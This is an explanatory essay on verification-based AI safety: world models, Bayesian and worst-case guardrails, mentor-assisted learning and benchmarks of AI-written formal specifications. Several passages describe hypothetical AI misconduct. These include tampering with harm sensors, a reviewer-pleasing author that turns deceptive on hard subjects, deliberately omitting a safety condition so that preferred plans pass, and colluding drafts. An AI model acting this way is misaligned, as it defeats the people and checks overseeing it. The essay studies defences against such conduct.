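An attacker can also succeed with less knowledge than a defender needs. To cause a blackout, an AI needs only one series of actions that works, and it can try something else when it sees a step fail. To prove that no approved plan will cause a blackout, the verifier needs a model that is accurate enough for every such plan. An AI could also do great harm by accident, through a plan it could not carry out reliably.

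Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, since people can examine and correct assumptions that are written down. But testing can reveal mistaken assumptions that nobody thought to write down. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in systems that already had proofs, and built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of them.

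Engineers already have good models of robot arms and power grids, so they do not need the AI's. The argument matters most for tasks that people understand poorly, where an AI's private model could be much better than any model that people can audit. The AI could then correctly predict that a plan was dangerous even though the verifier had validly proved it safe in the audited model.

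## What can be guaranteed when the world model is uncertain?

Because nobody can be sure that a world model matches reality, engineers can at most guarantee a limit on the probability that the real system causes harm. They can calculate this limit by considering many possible models and weighting each by the evidence for it. Where the evidence is too thin to support such weights, they can assume the worst case instead. With either method, a guarantee strong enough to rely on can also block much of the AI's useful work.

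### Risk that builds up over time

The simplest calculation comes from Dalrymple and colleagues. Suppose a verifier has proved that a policy is safe for *n* steps within the world model, and the model has a chance of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step. The policy is then safe in the real world for all *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If *ε* is one in a million and the AI takes one step per second, the results are:

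| Steps | Running time | Probability of safety, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 0.905 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 0.37 |
| 10,000,000 | 4 months | 0.00005 |

These figures are minimums, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. After four months the policy may still be quite safe, but the proof no longer gives any reason to think so.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest fixed deployment periods. If each period is limited to 1,000 steps, the probability of staying safe through it is 0.999. But over a thousand periods, or a million steps, the probability again falls to about 0.37 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The time limit therefore helps only if people use the breaks between periods to improve the model. If they halved *ε* after every period, the system would stay safe with a probability of at least 99.8 percent, however many periods followed. They can do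 this only if the model's errors show up in the data before causing harm.

The formula also needs an *ε* that holds for the actions the AI chooses. Suppose one of a million available actions is dangerous, and the model mistakenly predicts that it is the best. A controller that picks actions at random will choose it about once in a million steps, but a strong planner that compares all the actions will choose it on the first step. An *ε* measured with the weaker controller would then be far too low for the planner. Dalrymple and colleagues offer the formula only as a very simple example, and it gives no way to find an *ε* that would still hold for a more capable AI.

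### Checking an action against several theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, estimate the risk of each action separately. An AI agent proposes an action, and a guardrail blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. The guardrail uses a list of theories about how the world works, each of which gives a probability of harm for every action. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and the guardrail updates it as data arrive:

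*P*(*τ* | *D*) ∝ *P*(*τ*) × *P*(*D* | *τ*).

*τ* is a theory, *D* is the data so far, and *P*(*D* | *τ*) is the probability of those data if *τ* is true. Scaling the results so that they add up to 1 across all theories gives each theory's posterior probability, or weight. Developers need a source of data about harm, which the paper leaves to future work, but they don't have to define harm formally.

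Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote is unsafe because the member who is right may be outvoted. Relying on the highest risk estimate is safe, since the true risk cannot exceed it, but one anxious member could then block every action. The paper's rules therefore take account of how plausible each theory is.

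For example, suppose the robot arm's planner requests a move, and the guardrail has three theories about the arm:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| The motor runs hot | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| The position sensor is broken | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The average risk is the sum of the last column, about 0.6 percent, so a guardrail with a 2 percent threshold would approve the move. But if the sensor is broken, the chance of harm is 50 percent.

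One of the paper's rules picks the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, and uses that probability as the bound. In the example, this is the broken-sensor theory, so the bound is 50 percent and the guardrail blocks the move.

This largest-product rule applies to independent data from an unchanging source. Given enough such data, the true theory ends up with the largest weight. The selected theory's product is by definition at least as large as the true theory's, and its weight is no larger, so its probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's. The proof does not establish how much data is enough. If the sensor works, further data will tend to reduce the weight of the broken-sensor theory. Once that weight falls below about 0.2 percent, the rule will select the hot-motor theory, and the bound will drop to 1 percent.

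What a working AI learns affects what it does next, so its data are not independent. For this case, the paper's guardrail ranks the theories by weight and shortlists each one whose weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any shortlisted theory.

To use this rule, developers choose *δ*, the highest probability of the guarantee failing that they will accept. If *α* is smaller than *δ* times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true theory stays on the shortlist forever, and the bound is always valid. This works because, if a theory is true, the chance that its weight ever falls below a twentieth of its starting value is at most one in twenty. The paper explains this by analogy with a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a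 share had more than a one-in-twenty chance of rising twentyfold, people could expect to make money by buying it and waiting.

Suppose the three theories about the arm started with equal priors of one third. For 95 percent confidence, *α* must be below 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.017. With *α* at 0.015, the broken-sensor theory has too little weight to make the shortlist, so the bound is 1 percent and the guardrail approves the move. For 99 percent confidence in the same move on the same evidence, *α* must be below about 0.0033. The broken-sensor theory then stays on the shortlist, so the bound is 50 percent and the guardrail blocks the move.

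The shortlist would be hard to compute for a realistic set of theories, but the paper also has a looser bound that doesn't need one. It divides the largest product by *δ* times the true theory's prior. In the example, this bound is 30 percent at 95 percent confidence, but at 99 percent confidence it is 150 percent and so sets no limit.

### When the true theory is missing

All these guarantees assume that the true theory is on the original list with a prior above zero. The paper gives an example of what can happen otherwise. Suppose the guardrail's list contains only two theories, that a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time or that it does so 20 percent of the time, and the coin is actually fair. Five more heads than tails make the first theory about a thousand times more probable than the second, and five more tails than heads do the reverse. Both will happen repeatedly as the tosses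 continue, so the guardrail will keep switching from near-certainty in one false theory to near-certainty in the other.

A complete theory of the real world would be far too large to compute with. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest deriving bounds from partial theories, much as people can imagine what could go wrong without explaining everything.

Adding theories makes it more likely that the true one is included, but it also lowers each theory's prior probability. With a thousand equally probable theories, 95 percent confidence requires an *α* below 0.00005. The shortlist then includes theories that the evidence has almost ruled out, and any one of them can block an action.

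Some errors remain even with unlimited data. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when the equipment *records* harm. Their predictions agree as long as the equipment works, but if the AI tampers with it, the new data will favour the wrong theory, the one about records. Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. With a small enough *α*, both theories very probably stay on the shortlist until the first tampering. If the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

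### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a bandit, a simple decision problem named after slot machines. The agent chose among ten arms up to 25 times. Each arm had some of ten possible features, and a hidden rule determined which features added to its average reward. The guardrail began with 1,024 theories, one for each possible rule, all equally probable. If any single reward exceeded a set level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The agent preferred arms with high average rewards, which were also more likely to cause an explosion.

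The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting to compare their two rules with a guardrail that used the average risk and one that knew the true theory. With *α* close to 0, the shortlist rule blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With *α* close to 1, the rule blocked very little and the agent exploded often. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as the average-risk guardrail, sometimes slightly better or slightly worse. The largest-product rule was about as cautious as the shortlist rule with a low *α*.

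This result is disappointing for the theorem because the conditions were unusually good. The list of theories was short and included the true one. Yet with 1,024 equal priors, the theorem guarantees nothing once *α* exceeds about 0.001, a range that very probably includes the middle settings where the agent could still earn a fair reward. In practice, the bounds held more often than the theorem guarantees, but with a large *α* the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion.

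Even the guardrail that used the true theory failed when its threshold was too high. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10 percent chance of an explosion, has a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion. The threshold therefore has to shrink as the number of actions grows.

### Replacing exact weights with a neural network

A computer can calculate exact weights for 1,024 theories, but for realistic problems a neural network would have to estimate them. An agent might then learn to find loopholes in the estimates. The 2024 paper also leaves this problem open, and it becomes more serious as the agent becomes more capable.

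In their 2025 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues add a precaution for situations that the system considers almost impossible. Because estimates of what would follow from such a situation are unreliable or even undefined, the guardrail can refuse to assess any proposal whose premise falls below a small probability. This is sensible, but a very capable AI would often propose things nobody has seen before, and the guardrail might refuse to assess those too.

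The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues deals with the danger that the estimating network, the Predictor, is itself misaligned. It groups possible Predictors by how well they score in training and proves that

*P*(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For example, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the risk is at most one in a million. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because a serious catastrophe would require many coordinated underestimates of harm, and that *C* is small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system.

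The 2026 bound also applies only to harm as calculated from the ideal posterior, while the 2024 bounds limit the true probability of harm if the true theory is among the candidates.

The new guardrail's threshold limits how much an action may raise the odds of harm. If the threshold allows the odds to triple, an action may raise the risk from one in a billion to three in a billion, or from 10 percent to 25 percent, which also triples the odds. Developers would therefore also need an absolute limit on risk for situations that are already dangerous.

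### Planning for the worst case

The alternative to weighting every theory is to use a credal set. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, require this set of probability distributions to be nonempty, closed and convex. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its own boundary. The value of an action *x* is its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set *K*(*x*):

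*v*(*x*) = min *E*_P[*r*], over all *P* in *K*(*x*).

The agent chooses the action for which this worst-case value is highest.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, perhaps because an opponent is setting them. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, so it always plays the second machine and can count on an average payout rate of at least 0.4. An agent that assumed probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 would play the first machine and might get only 0.3. But a standard agent that treated all the permitted values as equally likely would also play the second machine.

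A similar calculation can limit the risk of injury from the robot arm. Suppose the share of moves on which the gripper overshoots into the marked zone is known only to be between 0 and 5 percent, while good records show that a worker's hand is in the zone 1 percent of the time. If the two events are independent, the worst-case chance of an injury is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. But if they might be linked, for example because hot days affect both the motor and the workers, the gripper could overshoot every time a hand is there, which makes the worst case one in 100. With a limit of one in 1,000, the verifier would approve the move in the first case and block it in the second, so the result depends on which links the modellers are willing to rule out.

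Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism combines credal sets with ordinary probability. Modellers use probabilities where they have good evidence and assume the worst case where they do not. For example, they can assign a tiny probability to all the air in a room rushing into one corner, but use worst-case reasoning for unknown software flaws. Dalrymple hopes that this mixture will block dangerous policies while still allowing useful ones.

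Infra-Bayesianism also relaxes the assumption that the list of hypotheses includes the true one. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest to an imaginary adversary, who may do anything the hypothesis does not exclude. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes a kind of hypothesis that recommends one action in each situation and gives a minimum result for that action, with no claim about any other. A guarantee based on such a hypothesis requires only that the stated minimums are correct.

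Partial hypotheses are especially useful when the world contains other intelligent agents. Suppose Alice and Bob are learning to play a game against each other, and each considers the same list of strategies the other might use. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on the list. So if Alice learns to play well, Bob may have no correct hypothesis about her strategy. Any AI that deals with people or other AI systems faces the same difficulty.

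Learning from new data is harder with worst cases than with ordinary probabilities. An observation rules out some possible futures, and the worst case among those that remain may favour a different plan from the one the agent started with. To prevent such reversals, an infra-Bayesian agent stores more than a probability distribution *μ* for each member of its set. It also stores a scale *λ* and an offset *b*, and the value of a plan with return *f* is the smallest value of

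*λE*_μ[*f*] + *b*

over all the members. The offset records how well the plan would have done in the futures that the agent has ruled out, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

### The search for a working example

People complained that Dalrymple's plan lacked prototypes. Early ideas for prototypes included an infra-Bayesian version of the video game *Super Mario*. Two years later, a supporter who had helped to explain the plan to a wider audience complained that no such prototype had appeared. The supporter argued that someone should have built one by then if it was simple, and that people ought to know if it wasn't. A sceptic expected the prototypes to fail, and wanted researchers to build them early for that reason.

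In 2026, Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. Because the worst case always lies at a corner of the set, the agent needs to store only the corners.

In the main safety test, one arm of a bandit pays out 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and the agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also occasionally costs 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is better but assumes the worst about whether the world is risky. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that started with a definite estimate of how common risky worlds are. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows everything about the world.

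| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the Bayesian agent with the wrong estimate and exactly as well as the one with the right estimate. When most worlds were safe, its regret was 39.6, about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's, because it avoided the better arm in case it was a trap. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds an average of 0.4 to regret, so this is equivalent to choosing it 99 times.

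The experiment shows that the method can run on a computer and that it protects against a bad estimate of a known danger. It does not settle whether a credal set can block a clever planner's unsafe policies while allowing useful ones, which is what Soares wanted a toy example to show. The designers had included the trap among the agent's hypotheses, so the experiment did not test an unforeseen hazard. The agent also faced only simple repeated choices, and Aryal and colleagues say scaling to large sets of hypotheses is still an open problem.

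Kosoy and Pathak studied how much computation such learning requires. They found an efficient algorithm for one special case, in which the reward is a linear function of the action and the outcome, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The algorithm's total regret over *T* rounds grows roughly as √*T*, so with four times as many rounds, total regret doubles and average regret per round halves. Regret here is the shortfall from the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is the most that an agent could be sure of getting even if it knew that hypothesis.

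They also proved that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient way to solve them and most experts doubt one exists. A model of the real world would be much more complicated than any of these versions. Practical systems would therefore have to use approximations, which may miss the true worst case, or find special structure in the problem.

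### Asking for help

Low regret does not make a learning algorithm safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, which is unacceptable when some mistakes are permanent. A guardrail that blocks every unfamiliar action avoids those mistakes, but the agent then never learns which unfamiliar actions are harmless.

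Their solution is to let the agent ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer in similar situations. They prove that, under standard assumptions, both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the running time, so the agent asks less and less often and its average performance approaches the standard it is compared with. This addresses one of the open problems in the 2024 Bayesian paper, which had suggested using a mentor to limit excessive caution.

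An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), proves that the total chance of a catastrophe can approach zero without using Bayesian weights. Other methods had guaranteed only that the average chance per step approaches zero, which is much weaker. For example, an agent that causes 100 accidents in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million has cut its average rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, even though its total number of accidents has risen tenfold.

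Help from a mentor suits jobs that people already know how to do safely, such as running a power grid. It is less useful for an AI that designs new organisms or machines, because the mentor may not know which designs are safe, and earlier answers may not apply to designs that new.

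## What if AI writes the world model and the specification?

Bayesian weights and credal sets both need a starting list of models, which someone has to write. An engineer could describe the robot arm in an afternoon. For an economy or a human body, AI systems would have to do most of the writing, and the guarantee would then depend on whether those systems described the world accurately and correctly specified what people want.

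### Why the plans need AI authors

People already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, self-driving cars and epidemics. Dalrymple and colleagues think this makes a model's assumptions easiest to see, but they doubt it can work for AI that deals directly with "human users, the world economy, or sensitive ecosystems". They suggest, as one alternative, having language models write probabilistic programs, which describe a system using random choices as well as fixed rules. Language models learned to program from code that people wrote, so people may be able to read the result. Dalrymple and colleagues expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

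The amount of material is also daunting. Dalrymple's 2022 plan would have AI systems go through about 2 million scientific papers to extract what the world model needs. For comparison, in *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) spent an average of 25 minutes writing and 15 minutes reviewing each formal specification for a short programming exercise. At 40 minutes per paper, 2 million papers would take one person more than 600 years of full-time work.

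Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate ordinary language or code into formal statements. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a way to train AI to do this with a translator and a prover. The translator turns a statement from the mathematical literature into formal language, and the prover tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, and the formal statement helps to prove others as the original did, the translation counts as correct and becomes training data. This method suits theorems better than safety rules. A mistranslated theorem is often false, so the proof fails. But if the translation of a safety rule leaves out a requirement, it is easier to prove that a system meets the rule.

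### How the original problem can return

Developers can train an AI author only on cases where someone can judge its work. An honest author and one that only seeks reviewers' approval could write the same statements in all those cases, just as the two networks gave identical answers in training. They could then differ once the subject became too hard for the reviewers. The approval-seeking author's skill at writing formal models would generalize to the new subject, but its honesty would not.

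Judgement can fail in the same way. An honest AI that has learned which details matter in familiar machines might not recognise the ones that matter in an unfamiliar machine. In either case, the verifier could produce a valid proof based on a flawed world model or specification.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis that as proof search and verification grow, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

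The robot arm shows how small the error can be. Suppose an AI writes the arm's world model from the motor's data sheet, which gives a maximum overshoot of 10 percent at temperatures up to 60 °C. Let *p* be the gripper's position, *d* the forward move requested, *p′* the new position and *T* the motor's temperature. The correct statement is:

If *T* ≤ 60, then *p′* ≤ *p* + 1.1*d*.

The AI writes:

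*p′* ≤ *p* + 1.1*d*.

The shorter statement looks reasonable, and it passes every test in a cool workshop. But at 80 °C the motor overshoots by 15 percent, enough for an approved move to carry the gripper into the forbidden zone. The proof checker finds no fault, because every step follows from the assumption it received. The omission also makes the arm seem more useful, because with the condition in place, the verifier would have blocked every forward move until a sensor confirmed that the motor was cool.

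The AI could have mistranslated the data sheet, for example by taking the temperature limit to apply to storage. Or everyone could have overlooked the condition, perhaps because the data sheet never mentioned temperature and the engineers never thought of it, since their motors had always run cool. The AI could also have left the condition out deliberately, knowing that it mattered, because a looser model would let through plans that the AI preferred.

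Mistranslation, omission and deliberate distortion all produce the same formula, so a reviewer can't tell them apart by reading it. Better training and closer reading should reduce mistranslations. Someone can find an omission only by knowing a fact that is in neither the source material nor the world model. Deliberate distortion becomes harder to find as the AI gets better at predicting what reviewers will check.

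People are also more likely to notice an error that makes the model too strict, because one that makes it too loose causes no complaints until it does harm. If the AI had written 60 percent instead of 10 percent, the arm would not make ordinary moves, and someone would investigate.

### How accurately AI writes specifications

Autoformalization has improved quickly. In 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that a language model could perfectly translate about a quarter of a set of mathematics competition problems into a formal language. Later tests cover programs, which are closer to what a safety specification has to describe.

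*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) contains 189 short programming tasks. For each, an AI reads a description in English and writes a specification in Lean. The specification has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines the acceptable outputs. In one task, the program removes item number *k* from a list, counting from zero. The right precondition is that *k* is less than the length of the list. If an AI wrote "less than the length minus one", the specification would no longer cover the last item, and a program could still pass verification no matter what it did when asked to remove that item.

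A specification passes the VERINA benchmark if it matches the human-written reference. The evaluation checks the match by proof where possible and otherwise by tests, typically about 5 right answers and 12 wrong inputs or outputs per task. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct programs for 72.6 percent of the tasks but correct specifications for only 52.3 percent.

Those tests were too easy. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an AI to look for weaknesses in AI-written specifications and write wrong programs that would satisfy them. Adding these programs' outputs to the tests raised the average number of wrong outputs per task from about 13 to more than 1,100. GPT-5.5's score for specifications fell from 68.8 to 44.4 percent, while its score for programs fell only from 96.8 to 86.2 percent.

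CLEVER is stricter. For each of its 161 tasks, an AI has to *prove* that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. In the original 2025 evaluation, no system managed this for more than 3 tasks.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with three AI agents that could use Lean and search its libraries. The agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 proved equivalence at least once for 67 tasks. Most of the remaining failures were not the agent's fault. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. The agent succeeded on 159 tasks if any reasonable reading of the English description counts as a correct specification.

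| Test | AI system | Successful specifications |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, original tests (Ye and colleagues) | o3 | 52.3% |
| VERINA, original tests (Bai and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 68.8% |
| VERINA, adversarial tests (Bai and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 44.4% |
| CLEVER, proved equivalent to the reference, 2025 | Best of several | 1.9% |
| CLEVER, proved equivalent to the reference, 2026 (Sosso and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% |
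| CLEVER, reasonable reading of the description (Sosso and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% |

The gap between 44 and 99 percent is partly due to the set-up. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each VERINA task, while Claude had several attempts, tools and written guidance. The judging also differed. The AI agents themselves decided whether a specification was a reasonable reading, although the researchers inspected Claude's decisions and found them reliable. In the adversarial tests, a second AI searched for wrong answers that such specifications would accept. The adversarial measure is more relevant to safety, since a strong planner would also be searching for such answers. Newer models would probably score higher on both measures.

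People and AI systems made different mistakes. Of the 80 faulty human specifications, 48 contained slips in Lean itself, such as writing "*A* and *B*" where the author meant "if *A*, then *B*". Claude made almost no such slips. It mostly left out constraints, such as the temperature condition for the arm. Guidance on edge cases and structure cut the number of faulty specifications from 10 to 2 per run, but more appeared when the researchers asked Claude to write several readings of each task.

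A successful proof was a poor sign that a specification was right. When the agents wrote programs to meet the human specifications and tried to prove the programs correct, they ran into only about half of the errors in the specifications. In most of the other cases they completed a proof despite the error, especially if it had made the specification weaker. Claude did this for 34 of the flawed entries.

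In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined another common signal, whether Lean accepts a specification as well formed. Lean accepted between 85 and 96 percent of the specifications GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for VERINA's tasks, depending on the software around the model. But a well-formed specification can still have the wrong meaning, and tests can also miss errors. Nair and colleagues demonstrated this with a specification that accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one in the tests, even though its precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle.

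Any program meets a specification like that. If *P* is the precondition, *Q* the postcondition and *C* the program, the proof has to show:

For every input *x*, if *P*(*x*) is true, then *Q*(*x*, *C*(*x*)) is true.

If *P* is false for every input, there is nothing to prove. A safety proof could be empty for the same reason if it covered only motor temperatures that never occur. Nair and colleagues built their example by hand, so it does not show how often AI systems make this mistake.

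Much of the evidence on AI-written world models comes from games. In 2025, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model read a game's rules and some records of play, then write a Python simulation of the game. In nine of ten games, a planner using these simulations matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly. Games are a favourable case because their rules are complete and replaying recorded games quickly exposes mistakes, advantages that an author modelling an economy would lack.

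### Human sign-off

Dalrymple wants several people to understand and approve every formal requirement, whoever drafts it. CLEVER shows how much this kind of review can miss. People wrote its short specifications, and other team members spent an average of 15 minutes reviewing each one, but half were still wrong. Nobody was trying to deceive the reviewers, who presumably knew as much as the writers.

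Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research gives another example in *Intent Formalization* (2026). GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong", but it doesn't require the result to include every common element, so a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check found the gap by altering correct answers and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

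Lahiri argues that checking specifications is the main bottleneck in making AI-written software reliable. A program can be tested against its specification, but only the user can ultimately judge whether the specification is right, because what the user wants is not written down anywhere else. He therefore proposes asking people about examples instead of formulas.

A system called TiCoder does this by generating several candidate programs and looking for inputs that give different outputs. If a user asks for the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" means the user wants each element only once. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on simple tasks, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent.

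Questions like these could have exposed the error in the arm's model. An engineer might be asked whether a move of 9 should still overshoot by at most 0.9 centimetres when the motor is at 80 °C. The method works even if the author is more capable than the engineer, as long as the engineer knows the answer and something other than the author chooses the questions. It fails when nobody knows the answer, as with the effect of a new molecule on human cells.

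### Small changes

Experts could also review the model one piece at a time. Dalrymple has proposed software that builds a large world model out of small changes, each of which a single expert can fully understand. This should help them catch mistakes that are visible within one change, and it spreads the work among people who know each subject.

Some errors appear only when changes are combined. Suppose a motor expert approves the 10 percent limit because the model covers only temperatures below 60 °C. A year later, a heat expert approves an extension to 80 °C because the new heat equations are correct. Each expert is right about their own change, but the combined model is wrong.

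Ammann's thesis describes infrastructure that could catch this. It would store the meaning of each statement in a model instead of storing the model as text, and it could reject a change submitted without a proof that the existing constraints still held. If the first change had included "only below 60 °C", the second would have triggered a conflict. But the software can't detect a conflict with an assumption that nobody recorded. An author who understood the whole model better than any reviewer did could also split a distortion across several changes that each looked harmless.

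### Independent drafts

Several AI systems could write the same specification separately and compare the results. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. People can confirm such a case mechanically, without being as capable as the AI systems that wrote the specifications. For the arm, one such case would be a move of 9 at 80 °C that one draft allows and the other blocks.

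The audit of CLEVER gives this method some support. Comparing specifications exposed most of the errors, including many that the proofs about programs had missed. The final list had 81 faulty entries. Of these, 80 had errors in the specification, and one had a faulty helper definition that the researchers found when they inspected Claude's work by hand. At least one of the other two agents, based on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, independently judged 77 of the 81 entries faulty.

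But a disagreement doesn't show which draft is right, or whether either is wrong. In 13 CLEVER tasks, the English description allowed more than one sensible reading, often because it didn't specify how to handle unusual inputs. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write all the sensible readings of 105 unsolved tasks, only 15 of its 290 drafts turned out to be equivalent to the human version. For a large world model, people might have to settle many such differences, some on subjects that only the drafts' authors understand.

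Agreement between specifications can also mislead. A few AI-written specifications matched faulty human ones because both contained the same mistake or relied on the same faulty definition. In other cases, the two were technically equivalent because no program could satisfy either.

A second draft is less useful when its author tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If each of two authors has a 5 percent chance of leaving out the temperature condition, and their mistakes are independent, both will leave it out 0.25 percent of the time. If both learned from the same data sheets, which never mention temperature, the chance that both leave it out could be close to 5 percent. AI systems from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their omissions are probably related. Comparing drafts gives even less protection if the authors cooperate to distort them deliberately.

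### Searching for counterexamples

Dalrymple has said he feels strongly that automated attackers should look for holes in the requirements. A counterexample is useful because people don't have to trust whoever found it. If an AI reports that the arm's specification would allow a thrown wrench, engineers can check the claim themselves.

A failure to find a counterexample is good evidence only if the attacker was capable enough and really tried. Before the audit of CLEVER, another team's automated tests had flagged only 18 of its specifications as defective. Bai and colleagues likewise say that their adversarial tests are limited by the ability of the AI that writes them. To check the work of a very capable AI, developers would need an equally capable attacker, and they would have to trust it when it reported no counterexamples.

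Bai and colleagues also started with a correct program for each task, so they could tell automatically when an output was wrong. A safety specification for a new technology has no correct version to check against, so people would have to judge each outcome, and an attacker might find a dangerous one that they did not recognise as dangerous.

### Comparison with accepted science

Developers can also check an AI's work against models that scientists already trust, as at level 2 of the scale Dalrymple and colleagues use. If an AI's model-writing system assigned almost no probability to a standard model of epidemics, something would probably be wrong.

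This check doesn't require reviewers to be more capable than the author, because they can rely largely on the results of centuries of experiments. It is the best defence against a careless error in a well-studied field. But it covers only what scientists have modelled. If the published models of the motor only cover temperatures up to 60 °C, an AI's model could agree with all of them and still be wrong at 80 °C.

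A capable AI may be right when it disagrees with accepted science. Reviewers who reject every such disagreement would keep errors in the world model that the AI had correctly identified, but accepting its explanations would mean relying on its honesty. New experiments can settle some of these disagreements, but it would be unsafe to test whether something causes a catastrophe.

### How far people must trust the author

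Developers could avoid much of the difficulty by having a weaker AI write the world model and the specification, as Dalrymple has suggested for specifications, and reserving the strongest AI for planning. A weaker AI is easier to supervise and less able to mislead people.

If a weaker AI writes the rules, the planner would be more capable than everyone who wrote or reviewed them, and better placed to find gaps. A stronger AI could close more of those gaps, but people would be less able to tell whether it had. The choice is easiest for machines that engineers already understand, since a weaker AI can describe them and an expert can check the description. It is hardest for biology and human society, where people would most want a stronger AI's help.

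Ammann's thesis treats this as an open question. The programme assumes that AI can greatly speed up formal modelling and verification without people having to trust it blindly. But Ammann adds that how much AI helps "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". The programme is watching how well alignment methods generalize as AI capabilities advance, and whether it should assume that leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". If the models do not, developers would have to limit AI to work that people can check themselves.

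## Does the cost of verification grow faster than AI capability?

Even if people fully trust the world model and the specification, someone still has to prove that the AI's output meets them. If proofs became harder to produce faster than AI became better at producing them, a verifier would end up blocking almost everything that a very capable AI proposed. Whether this is likely depends on the kind of cost, and arguments about verification often mix up four:

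- writing the world model and the specification
- finding a proof that an output meets the specification
- checking the proof once it exists
- proving something about a neural network's weights, for example that the robot arm's planner will never request an unsafe move.

The arm's verifier avoids the last cost entirely, because it blocks unsafe requests without examining the planner.

### Why checking is cheaper than finding

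Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,000,036,000,099. They could try dividing it by each prime number in turn, but none of the first 78,498 primes divides it evenly. The next prime, 1,000,003, does, and the other factor is 1,000,033. Checking this answer takes a single multiplication.

Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. If there are 100 rules and earlier theorems to try at each step, there are 10⁴⁰ possible 20-step proofs. A proof checker only has to confirm the 20 steps it is given.

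A long search can still be worthwhile, because a proof holds however long it took to find. In 2023, engineers reported a proof that a circuit correctly divides one 64-bit number by another. The computer took seven and a half hours, but the proof never has to be repeated for that design. Nobody could have tested every case, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of inputs.

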